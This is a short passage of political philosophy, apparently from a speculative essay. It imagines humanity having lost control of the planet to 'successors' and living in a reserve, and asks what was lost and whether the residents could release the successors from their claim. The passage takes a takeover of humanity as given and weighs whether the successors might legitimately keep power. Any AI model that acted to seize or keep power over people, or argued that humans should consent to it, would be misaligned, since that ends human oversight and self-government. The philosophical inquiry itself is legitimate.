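Individualists have some trouble explaining what was lost, because if we divide humanity's loss of control among the people who suffered it, almost everyone has lost almost nothing. Before the successors, eight billion people together decided most of what happened on the planet, but hardly any of them had a noticeable say. In a reserve of ten million, one person's vote would count for more than it did in most large countries.

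Republicans can answer that each resident objects to the successors' ability to overrule her and everybody she could ever vote with, not to the loss of her tiny share of power. Her complaint is no weaker when millions of others have it too. On this account, the human species isn't wronged merely because it is no longer the most powerful. Someone who grieves over that may be like a citizen of a declining empire, who has lost something she cared about without being wronged.

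Who holds the claim also determines who can release the successors from it. If it belonged to the reserve as a community, its parliament could vote to let them keep their power. If it belongs to individuals, a majority can't give up the claim of a woman who voted against. The successors might then have to do what they could for her in particular, such as helping her settle beyond their reach, if such a place exists. Nor could today's residents give up the claims of people who aren't born yet. Kolodny thinks we have our claims from birth, so the successors would have to ask each new generation to release them.
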